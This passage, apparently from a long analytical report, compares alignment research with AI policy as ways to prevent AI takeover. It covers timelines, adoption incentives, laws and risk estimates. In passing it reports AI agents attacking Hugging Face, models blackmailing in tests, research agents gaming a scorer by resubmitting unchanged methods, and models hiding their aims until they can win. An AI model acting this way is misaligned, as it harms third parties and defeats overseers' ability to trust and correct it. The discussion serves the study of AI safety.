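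The money is similarly uneven. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the better-known governance groups, spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025. That year FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical research, raised more than $30 million from several funders. This compares one group's lobbying with another's total grants, so the true gap between the two kinds of work is probably smaller. The gap exists partly because US charities that offer donors a tax deduction can do only limited lobbying, and many foundations can't easily give to the groups that are free to do more. The imbalance may be shrinking, since Anthropic has given $20 million to start a bipartisan advocacy group.

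CeSIA's head thinks most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. This is a guess from someone who runs an advocacy organisation, as the essay presenting it acknowledges. According to the same essay, 40 members of Congress have publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, but only about three push for safety even when it disadvantages them.

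The advocates' reply weakens the sceptic's inference, because we can learn little about what several hundred people would achieve from a few dozen failing to get strong laws past an industry with hundreds of lobbyists. SB 1047 suggests that a small effort can get a bill most of the way, since it failed only when the governor vetoed it. But the small size of past efforts isn't evidence that larger ones would work. Companies could respond by spending more, and some of the biggest shifts of 2026 followed incidents that advocates did nothing to cause. OpenAI asked California for a stronger law after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Clayton began talking about mandatory reporting after the same summer. Advocates can say, as Ngo did in 2018, that crises help only those who have prepared. That seems right, but it means that how much advocacy achieves depends heavily on when accidents happen.

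### The two records on one scale

The table places each effort at the highest step it has reached with no gap below it.

| Step | Alignment research | AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An idea exists | MIRI's theory; the Superalignment team's full plan | An international halt |
| 2. Shown to work, or formally proposed | Debate; weak-to-strong training; most interpretability | SB 1047; the FRONTIER Act |
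| 3. Adopted | Monitoring of written reasoning | SB 53; the EU's general-purpose rules; the White House accord; Anthropic's pledge to pause, until February 2026 |
| 4. Changes what leading developers do | Training on feedback and written principles | Nothing lasting; the pauses of 2026 did so briefly |
| 5. Holds for superhuman systems | Nothing | Nothing |

Technical research is one step ahead because of a single programme, training on feedback and written principles. That training spread because it made products better. Governance usually involves getting companies to do things they would rather not do, so it is harder for a rule to reach step 4, but it means more when one does. Apart from that training programme, the most advanced work on both sides is at step 3. Monitoring of written reasoning is becoming less reliable, and the EU has only just started to use its powers.

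On a strict reading, the first premise fits the record up to December 2026. None of the American measures in force lets an official stop a dangerous training run or release. The Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market, but it hasn't done so, and a restriction wouldn't stop a company from training the model elsewhere. If success means keeping superhuman systems safe, the same table gives much less support to the second premise, that research is more likely to succeed, because nothing in the research column has reached step 5 either.

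## Short timelines and both kinds of work

Short timelines seem to favour research because laws are slow. A legislature has to hold hearings, vote and set a date for the law to take effect, whereas a researcher with a good result can put it into the company's next model without legislative approval. If only a few years remain, a training method found now may still be used in time, while a bill introduced now may take effect too late.

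Some research does move that fast. Leike's team cut blackmail in tests to almost nothing within a few months in 2025. But the team was adjusting a kind of training that Anthropic already used, much as an official might tighten an existing regulation. A new kind of law should be compared with a new kind of method, and new methods have taken years.

### From proposal to use

The obvious research example is learning from human feedback, the most successful method so far, and the obvious policy example is the EU AI Act. Learning from human feedback began in its modern form with *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having a person choose about 900 times between two short clips of its attempts. Both timelines below start at step 2 of the five-step scale.

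| | Learning from human feedback | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | June 2017: the backflip paper | April 2021: the Commission proposes the Act |
| On the way | 2019–2020: OpenAI applies it to language models, then to writing summaries | December 2022: governments add general-purpose AI to the draft; December 2023: negotiators agree on the text |
| First use | January 2022: OpenAI makes it standard in the models it sells to developers | August 2025: duties on general-purpose models begin |
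| Full effect | November 2022: ChatGPT | August 2026: the Commission can enforce those duties |
| Total | 5 years 5 months | 5 years 4 months |

The near-tie depends partly on the choice of dates. Human feedback took four years and seven months to reach its first paying customers. The Commission's 2021 text had no duties for general-purpose models, so if the count for those rules starts with the governments' draft, they took only about three years and eight months to reach enforcement.

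The delays also had different causes. Training with human feedback probably had to wait until language models were good enough to make it worthwhile. About half of the EU's delay came after negotiators had agreed on the text, because the law gave companies and regulators time to prepare. A legislature can shorten that period, as California did with SB 53, which took effect three months after Newsom signed it. California needed 23 months from the introduction of SB 1047 in February 2024 until SB 53 took effect, though it ended up with a much weaker law.

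Both cases are successes, so each makes its side look quicker than it usually is. Debate between AIs dates from 2018 and is still at step 2, and most bills never become law.

### How much time forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, has changed its estimates more sharply than most. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved member Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August the group said its timelines had become only slightly shorter.

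Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given this less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November.

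All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This means an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Much depends on a single estimate from METR, which wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. METR measured the speed-up on tasks with clear scoring and couldn't publish some of the underlying data, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」* (2026), a Japanese news report. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt these would change the conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

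Other people who take short timelines seriously are a little more cautious. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Christiano, who led the 2017 work on human feedback and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, told an interviewer that, at the current pace, superintelligence had about a one in three chance of arriving within a year.

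Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with Kokotajlo mainly about whether AI systems can speed up AI research without much more computing power and data. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil sees about a 20 per cent chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, but that it could take until 2028 or 2029.

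Expert panels predict later dates still. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) in 2047. Those dates assume that it arrives this century. The survey's definition is demanding, requiring AI to beat nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

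Recent experience counts against the panels' forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd had underestimated it too, even though he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Results from 18 months don't settle what will happen over 20 years, but they are a reason to plan for shorter timelines.

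So the time left could be about one year on Kokotajlo's view, 14 on Erdil's and more than 20 on the panel's. They are also forecasting different events. A company could automate its own research years before AI can do everyone else's job. The earlier event matters more for alignment, because that is when people start to lose track of how the next system was made.

### Whether AI systems can do the alignment work in time

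Supporters of research can answer that human feedback took five years because humans did all the work. The same progress might take months if AI systems take over alignment research, and legislatures have no equivalent way to speed up.

The best evidence for this is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study published in August. It covered ten ways models misbehave, including deception, flattery, power seeking and giving in to users who try to get round the safety rules. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train a small model with it for about half an hour, and post the score for the others to build on.

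A separate program scored the methods, so the agents never saw the test questions. A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, much like the measure in the weak-to-strong experiments. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the scores, which falls to zero if any test fails to improve. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

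The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents didn't know about, and kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, who supplied 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved the safety score and left the model's other abilities intact. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, while the humans closed 20 per cent. Starting from a human idea didn't help the agents.

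The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues say. The humans submitted one idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it includes some luck. The 28 humans also may not have been the strongest people in the field. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the humans $150, so a company could run a large number of agents.

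A second, smaller experiment is closer to what the optimists have in mind, because the weaker model did the aligning. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Training on this data, only about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65 per cent on an automated alignment audit. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

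So the time from idea to working fix may have shrunk to days for failures that developers can already measure. The study doesn't show the same for problems whose answers nobody can check, and Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to such problems. The title on Anthropic's website is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title reflects this limit by dropping "Reliably" and adding "Well-characterized".

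They also expect the pace to drop. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, but some failures may only appear when a model works on its own for days, and each attempted fix could take many long runs. Alignment could then improve more slowly than the models' other abilities. The agents also cheated occasionally. Monitoring caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. An agent trying harder to avoid detection might have got away with more.

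Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) why the step to uncheckable problems is so large, even if the AIs doing the research aren't sabotaging it. Somebody eventually has to combine all the evidence into an estimate of how likely the next model is to be secretly pursuing its own aims. That is one of the fuzzy tasks on which Leike's team made little progress. Human judgement about it is unreliable, so training an AI on human approval teaches it to make mistakes that people don't notice.

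Combining the evidence is hard even if every piece is sound. Suppose three tests would each miss a dangerous model one time in ten. If their blind spots are unrelated, all three will miss it one time in a thousand, but if they share the same blind spot, all three will still miss it one time in ten. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, as a reader of Leike's essay objected, and they may produce far too much research for people to find the shared blind spots. In most sciences later experiments expose such errors, but an AI company might release the model before that happens.

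Progress on other tasks fits this pattern. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that when results are easy and inexpensive to check, AI systems can handle software tasks about 20 times as long as those they can handle on METR's tests. Its author had expected a factor of about four. AI will probably also help first with the parts of alignment that are easiest to check.

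Kokotajlo thinks a few months would probably not be enough to solve alignment, even with AI systems as good as human experts. A misaligned model that understood its situation could hide its aims, so developers wouldn't quickly learn whether a fix had worked. He also expects companies to change how they build AI several times on the way to superintelligence, and some of those changes could force developers to stop and redo earlier work. He isn't sure human researchers alone could solve the problem even in a decade, but he thinks a solution is plausible in that time if they had trustworthy AI researchers for the last few years.

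Kokotajlo's estimate is a judgement, and Garriga-Alonso, who expects each model to be a good judge of the next, would reject the part about hidden aims. Still, the August study doesn't contradict it, since the study tested only failures that are already visible.

### Laws passed after a shock

Supporters of policy similarly reply that governments can move quickly after a disaster. In the autumn of 1937 more than 100 Americans, many of them children, died after taking a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide. Its maker had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing whether the mixture was safe, and the law didn't require it to. Officials could seize the stock only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

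Congress had been arguing over a stronger food and drug law since 1933. After the deaths, it added a clause that made companies give the Food and Drug Administration evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. President Roosevelt signed the law in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths became known, and the clause applied immediately. One weakness was that a company could go ahead if the agency didn't object within a set period, normally 60 days. But the clause was a binding check before release. SB 1047 attempted such a check in a different form, and no American AI law yet contains one.

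That speed was possible because most of the bill had existed for years, as had an agency that could enforce it. The United States has no such agency for frontier AI, though it has draft bills, including the FRONTIER Act. Europe has both a law and an office to enforce it.

The response to the 2026 incidents has been quick by government standards but mostly non-binding. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The White House accord followed 11 weeks later, and the task force under Clayton a few days after that. California's lawsuit came 18 weeks after the attack. By 26 November, Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* was reporting calls from senators for action on AI and plans for joint guardrails. If Congress moved as fast as it did in 1938, it would pass a law by about March 2027, so it is too early to say that it has been slower.

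But the attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, and it may have been too small a shock to produce a law like that of 1938. Advocates can't control whether a bigger one comes. The reply also depends on a survivable disaster coming before a fatal one. If AI systems hide their aims until they can win, as Kokotajlo fears, legislators might get no warning, and researchers might have no early failures to learn from.

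### With two, five or fifteen years left

The table shows when each kind of result would arrive if work on it started in December 2026 and took as long as it did in the earlier case.

| Earlier case | Time it took | Arrival if started now | Within 2 years? | Within 5? | Within 15? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting existing training (blackmail) | About 4 months | April 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
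| Law after a disaster (1938) | About 8 months | August 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State disclosure law (SB 1047 to SB 53) | 23 months | November 2028 | Just | Yes | Yes |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | 3 years 8 months | August 2030 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whole EU AI Act | 5 years 4 months | April 2032 | No | No, by months | Yes |
| Human feedback | 5 years 5 months | May 2032 | No | No, by months | Yes |
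| Debate | Over 8 years, still at step 2 | After mid-2035 | No | No | Probably |

On a two-year timeline, neither side has time for anything fundamentally new at its usual pace. Research has the advantage in small improvements, because companies can keep adjusting their training and set AI agents to work on every failure they can measure. These improvements are the least likely to matter for superhuman systems, though. Policymakers could pass another state disclosure law or make fuller use of Europe's existing powers, but a binding federal law would still face Trump's veto. Anyone who agrees with Kokotajlo has to plan for even less time. On that view, the most useful work on both sides is whatever is nearly finished, except for a rule that would delay development and so lengthen the time available.

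On a five-year timeline, a new method and a comprehensive law would both arrive a few months too late. AI systems doing research could easily make up those months for the method, provided its results can be checked. If they can't, the old pace of research is the better guide. Policy would also gain something, because a new president would take office with almost three years left, enough time for rules as narrow as Europe's duties on general-purpose models. A supporter of research who expects five years therefore can't rely on the slowness of laws, and has to argue that AI systems will do well at the kind of alignment work that people can't check.

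With fifteen years, roughly Erdil's median, either side could fail at one full attempt, make a second at the pace of the earlier cases, and have four years left. Debate, or something like it, would probably have time to come into use. A legislature could pass a weak law, discover its gaps through an incident, as California did with SB 53, and strengthen it more than once.

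## Whether the two bets depend on each other

Comparing how long a new method and a new law take assumes that either could prevent a takeover without the other. For research, that depends on the third premise, that developers will use a solution once it exists. If some won't, a law would have to require them to, so research can't succeed unless policy does too.

### Methods that sell and methods that cost

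The best evidence for the premise is training on human feedback, which spread through the industry without any law requiring it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that people preferred the full-sized model trained this way to the original GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. On tasks that required using only the information in the request, it made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

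The trained model at first had an alignment tax, meaning it did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing in some of the original pre-training removed much of that loss, and people liked the answers just as much. Ouyang and colleagues warned that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption", and considered theirs a low-tax one. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports that the technique was standard practice by December 2023, and estimates that training the reward model took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing used for pre-training.

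Other safety training has reduced a model's abilities far more. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with an open reasoning model that gave harmful answers to 60.4 per cent of a set of harmful questions. They trained it on 1,000 examples of immediate refusal, and the rate fell to 0.8 per cent. But the model's average score on three tests of mathematics and science fell from 63.4 to 32.5 per cent, below the 40.8 per cent scored by the model it was built from, which had no special training in reasoning. The safety training took ten minutes on eight chips, so the lost ability was nearly its only drawback. A company that sells a reasoning model would be very unlikely to accept that trade.

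A gentler version, with examples that reason at length before refusing, lowered accuracy by only about seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8 per cent of the questions. The example question that Huang and colleagues print asks for the f-word in Spanish, so these experiments are some way from showing how to prevent a takeover.

In earlier work, the trade-off between safety and reasoning ability seemed unavoidable, at least when safety training follows reasoning training. Later work gives more reason for hope. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several ways to reduce it, such as freezing the parts of a model that matter most for reasoning while safety training changes the rest. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring any loss of usefulness instead of assuming one.

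So the premise holds for methods that improve a product, but is doubtful for methods that make it much worse. Many methods for superhuman systems might do neither. Customers noticed the better answers that human feedback produced, but they wouldn't notice a method that only stopped a system from seizing control in a situation that hadn't yet arisen.

*Sociotechnical AI safety* (Krueger, 2023) gives an economic reason to expect developers to spend too little on such methods. Safety is expensive, for example when a company must keep a person involved in every decision, and preventing extinction is a common good. The developer pays the whole cost but gets only a small share of the benefit.

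Companies have also neglected safety methods that were easy to use. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who is about to become a professor of public policy at Harvard, gave three examples to the podcast host Liron Shapira in June 2026. A version of ChatGPT became excessively flattering in 2025, xAI's Grok praised Hitler, and Grok later let users make fake nude pictures of real people. Casper says that by the end of 2023 researchers understood the first two problems well enough to prevent them, and that xAI could have prevented the third by not allowing it. The companies eventually fixed all three, which somewhat supports the premise. But they did so after the harm was done, and a takeover would leave no time for a later fix.

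### How one careless developer can undo the care of others

Casper's best example of the problem comes from image generators. In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2, with filtered training data, blocks on certain requests and bans for people who misused it. Casper, who has studied AI-generated fake pornography, says he has never found evidence that any online community regularly used DALL-E 2 to make it. That August another developer released Stable Diffusion, a comparable system that anyone could download. Its training images came from the internet and included a lot of pornography. People have built on it and its successors ever since, and OpenAI's precautions did almost nothing to stop them.

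How much a safety method reduces the risk of takeover depends on which developers adopt it. Suppose ten developers can each build a system capable of taking over, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of losing control of it. The chance that at least one loses control is about 40 per cent. If nine of them adopt a perfect method, that risk falls to 5 per cent, so partial adoption can help a lot. But a developer who skips a safety method is probably careless in other ways too. If the tenth developer has a 50 per cent chance of losing control, the overall risk is at least 50 per cent, whatever the others do.

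The comparison with image generators is partly unfair to research. DALL-E 2 could not stop Stable Diffusion, but a safe superhuman system might help its developer detect and stop a dangerous rival, as Carlsmith points out. The developer would need a large enough lead to do this. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States stopped on its own, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

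### What research needs from policy

Alignment research could benefit from the extra time that a pause or a limit on training would provide. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². It would also restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence. But alignment researchers couldn't train stronger models to study, because even DeepSeek-R1, an open model from early 2025, used about four times the 10²⁴ limit. If the hard problems appear only in more capable models, researchers would lack the models they need to use the extra time well.

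Research also depends on policy to reach developers who wouldn't adopt a costly method voluntarily. A binding rule changes their incentives, because a company that accepts the alignment tax no longer loses ground to a rival that doesn't.

Some alignment research also depends on access to developers' models. Apollo Research could test OpenAI's models for deception because OpenAI cooperated. Huang and colleagues used models that anyone can download, so their results don't show what similar training would cost a frontier developer. Independent researchers can't find out unless a developer lets them or a law like the EU's makes the developer admit outside experts. Without that access, outsiders can't easily check even the claim that developers will adopt safety methods because they are cheap.

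### What policy needs from research

A law that forbids unsafe systems needs a way to tell which ones are unsafe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers make a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It describes four kinds of argument: that the system is incapable of causing one, that controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one, and that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

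Regulators can use the argument from incapability with relatively little help from alignment research, but it fails for a superhuman system. The other three arguments require methods that researchers don't yet have for such systems. A law could therefore require a safety case that nobody could honestly write for a superhuman system. In practice, this would ban such systems, as some of the law's supporters would want.

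Evidence alone may not change much either. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases would have only a relatively small effect on what companies do, especially the less responsible ones. If he is right, the research needs a rule that makes companies act on it, and the rule still needs the research to define what companies must do.

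A treaty would also need ways to catch cheating. MIRI's draft would have states track AI chips from the factory and keep any cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in monitored facilities. Inspectors would initially need physical access, while engineers developed tamper-resistant devices on the chips to show whether a company was training a new model or running an old one. Much of this work is technical, but it is hardware security rather than alignment research, so a treaty could go into force before anyone had solved alignment.

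Unless people are willing to keep the halt forever, they will eventually need alignment research to succeed so that they can end the treaty safely. MIRI's researchers concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. Research such as Hubinger's work on model organisms could help create it.

### Casper's essay and Byrnes's reply

Casper's *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (March 2025) started an argument about whether research could be enough. He wrote that alignment guarantees safety only if the people who control AI are reliably benevolent and responsible, and if no catastrophe comes from systemic effects, the harm that emerges from many systems and decisions together. He thought both conditions were highly uncertain. His concern about systemic effects resembles Großmann's claim that well-behaved systems can do harm together.

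Casper expects advanced AI to spread, as other transformative technologies have, so he thinks some developers will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless. He compares AI to nuclear technology. Engineers have virtually solved the problem of making nuclear technology do what its users want, since power stations reliably produce energy and bombs reliably destroy cities, but the danger of nuclear war remains because of institutions. He therefore wants the AI safety community to prioritize government capacity, transparency and accountability, and preparation for disasters.

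Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, replied that practically every alignment researcher he could think of already agreed that a technical solution wouldn't be enough. He objected to the suggestion that a technical solution might not be necessary. Without one, he wrote, more and more people would get hold of a recipe for powerful systems that don't care whether humans live or die, which would be highly profitable to use.

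Byrnes thinks people can avoid extinction only by never building superintelligence, or by both developing adequate safety practices and making sure that the relevant people follow them. He thinks all three are very hard. He compares the problem to laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, where some researchers take inadequate precautions, but that doesn't mean inventing better ones was a waste of time. He wants one group to make the safe equipment cheap and easy to use while another campaigns for laboratories to use it.

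Casper answered that he didn't oppose alignment solutions, but thought frontier companies gave them more attention than their usefulness justified. He also said that people were more likely than not already good enough at alignment. He and Byrnes disagree mainly about this, because Byrnes expects future AI to be different in ways that make alignment much harder. The failures of 2025 support Casper's view of existing products, but they are poor evidence about superhuman systems, for the same reasons that good behaviour in current models is.

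Another reader objected to the word "neverending". The reader argued that systems far smarter than people would transform institutions, so the coordination problems that worry Casper might last a few decades at most. Casper suspected that this view relied on a small group taking control of the world, which the reader denied.

Casper has since taken a harder line, telling Shapira that he supports a pause and would also halt research on aligning superhuman systems with their creators' goals, partly because he thinks this research encourages companies to build them. Shapira thought they disagreed mainly about whether people would get second chances, since Casper expects most mistakes to be correctable. Casper partly agreed, but said that even a sudden catastrophe would probably happen because someone had ignored known precautions.

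### The odds in each case

The odds depend heavily on whether both kinds of work are needed. Suppose research has a 40 per cent chance of finding a method that works, policy has a 10 per cent chance of producing adequate binding rules, and neither outcome affects the other. These numbers are only for illustration, and the section "Numerical estimates of success" gives estimates that people have made.

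If both bets are needed, the chance of success is 0.4 × 0.1, or 4 per cent. If either is enough, failure requires both to fail, so the chance of success is 1 − (0.6 × 0.9), or 46 per cent. The table shows how these chances change if extra effort adds five percentage points to one bet's chance of success.

| | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|
| Research 40%, policy 10% | 4% | 46% |
| Research rises to 45% | 4.5% | 50.5% |
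| Policy rises to 15% | 6% | 49% |

If both must succeed, raising policy's odds by five percentage points does four times as much good as raising research's odds by five, because policy is less likely to succeed. If either is enough, research is the better choice.

Most people should be unsure which case they are in. Let *r* be the chance that research succeeds, *g* the chance that policy succeeds, and *w* the probability that both are needed. For each point added, the advantage of choosing research over policy is

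$$(r - g)(1 - 2w)$$

So if research is more likely to succeed, it is the better choice only when *w* is below one half. Someone can accept that alignment research has much better odds than policy and still do more good in policy, if they think success will more likely than not require both.

The result assumes that the same effort adds the same number of percentage points to either chance of success. If the effort instead raised either chance by half, the choice wouldn't matter when both are needed, since 60 per cent of 10 per cent and 40 per cent of 15 per cent are both 6 per cent. The section "Whether the likelier success is the right choice" covers what an additional dollar buys.

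The chances of research succeeding and of binding rules being adopted probably affect each other. If the rules had a 10 per cent chance of being adopted, and gave researchers enough time to raise their chance of success from 40 to 60 per cent, the chance of getting both would be 6 per cent instead of 4.

### A solution that spreads without a law

Supporters of research can argue that *w* is low because developers would adopt a cheap and complete solution without a law, as they did human feedback. Adding artificial text to a model's training data might be as easy to adopt. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), it requires no new algorithms and seems to have only a marginal effect on general abilities.

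Developers also have a selfish reason to prevent a takeover. Many people wanted the pictures that Stable Diffusion could make and DALL-E 2 couldn't, so there was demand for the careless product, but hardly anyone wants a system that will turn on its owner. Even a reckless company or a hostile government would want its AI to obey it, and would copy a free method that ensured this. People could still do terrible things with an obedient AI, but that is a different danger from AI takeover. On this view, research that lowers the alignment tax serves the same purpose as a law that requires companies to align their systems.

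This is a good argument, and it means Krueger's common-good problem shrinks as the tax falls. But even a method with a low tax has to reach every developer before one of them builds a dangerous system without it. Developers would also have to believe that the method worked and that they needed it, even though they might see no difference in their products.

The argument also depends on how hard alignment is. If it is like improving a steam engine, companies may well solve it through a series of inexpensive adjustments that they make for their own reasons. If it is like the Apollo programme, the solution will probably be expensive, and some developers will try to skip it unless a law stops them.

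## Numerical estimates of success

People who work on AI risk have published probability estimates, but almost all of them give the chance of a disaster rather than the chance that a line of research or a law will succeed. Comparing alignment research with governance means estimating how much each would lower the chance of disaster, and the answer depends on which disaster the forecaster had in mind.

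### What the percentages describe

In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent. He put the chance of a takeover by systems that people build themselves, before AI has replaced nearly all human mental work, at 15 per cent. He also estimated a 46 per cent chance that humanity will irreversibly mess up its future, by any route, within ten years of building powerful AI. "Christiano's estimate" could refer to any of these three figures.

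Many people have misread Kokotajlo's best-known estimate. The title of a video interview with him gave AI a 70 per cent chance of going "horribly wrong", which they took as the odds of extinction. The consultancy Timewell points out that he meant a very large catastrophe in which AI systems take control, with extinction as only one possibility.

An overall estimate also combines how hard the problem is with how well people respond to it. Carlsmith separates these in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*. His "problem profile" consists of facts that nobody can change, such as which kinds of training tend to produce scheming models. His "competence profile" is the range of problems that our civilisation could solve, or at least survive with some losses. Research and policy can both widen that range. Two people who both estimate a 50 per cent chance of success may therefore disagree about both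 factors, because one expects a hard problem and a good response, while the other expects an easier problem and a careless response.

Optimism about an alignment method doesn't necessarily lower someone's estimate of doom by much. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes*, an Alignment Forum post, describes two plans that its author considers practical and only a small burden on developers. He still puts his chance of doom "in the vague 50% range" because many other things could go wrong.

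Direct forecasts of research success have a further problem, because someone has to judge whether the research succeeded. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on whether researchers will solve the control problem before a weak form of general AI exists. Forecasters can check fairly easily whether a system has passed a list of tests for general ability, but they have no agreed test for a solution to the control problem, so in practice they are predicting what the judges will accept. Kokotajlo gives his forecast in words instead of numbers. He thinks people will probably solve alignment if governments carry out his preferred plan really well, but overall he thinks they won't solve it in time.

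### Carlsmith's six steps

The most influential early estimate came from Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He broke the danger into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people can build AI systems that plan, act on their plans and understand their strategic position, and can afford to | 65% |
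| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith revised his overall figure to more than 10 per cent. Greater confidence about timelines wouldn't explain the whole increase, since raising the first probability to 100 per cent and leaving the rest unchanged gives only about 8 per cent.

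Alignment research mostly acts on the third step, and policy on the second, fourth and fifth. Because the probabilities are multiplied together, taking a fixed number of points off a smaller one reduces the risk more. Lowering the third step from 40% to 30% removes a quarter of the risk, while lowering the second from 80% to 70% removes an eighth. On Carlsmith's numbers, research therefore has a modest advantage if a ten-point reduction is equally hard to achieve at either step, but nobody knows whether it is.

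Multiplying best guesses also hides how uncertain they are. Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that the spread around an estimate matters at least as much as the estimate itself. Suppose a disaster needs two steps, and each has either a 10 or a 90 per cent chance of happening, with both values equally likely. On average each step has a 50 per cent chance, so the disaster has a 25 per cent chance. But that average covers four equally likely cases, in which the risk is 81, 9, 9 and 1 per cent. The risk is below 10 per cent in three of them, and most of the average comes from the 81 per cent case.

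Bates reads this optimistically, as showing that people probably live in a low-risk world. He grants that a pessimist could point to the other worlds, where the risk is likely to be much higher than the average. The result also depends on the steps being unrelated. If the same hidden fact makes both steps likely or both unlikely, the average rises to 41 per cent.

The spread in risk estimates matters to the choice between research and policy because extra work may be wasted in many of the possible cases. There is little risk left to remove if it is only 1 per cent, while at 81 per cent a small improvement in alignment techniques may not be enough, and only a halt to AI development might help.

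### Surveys

Surveys include many more people but give less useful numbers. AI Impacts, a research group, has run four surveys of AI researchers, most recently in December 2024 with 1,580 respondents. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a web page that collects estimates, gives the researchers' figure as 10 per cent and notes that their survey gave no time frame. A 10 per cent risk over 20 years calls for a different response from the same risk over 500 years.

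The wording of the question also affects the answers. In the group's 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. When the question specified that this would happen because people couldn't control AI systems, the median answer was 10 per cent. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so they didn't necessarily contradict themselves, but the gap is a reason not to read much into a difference of five points.

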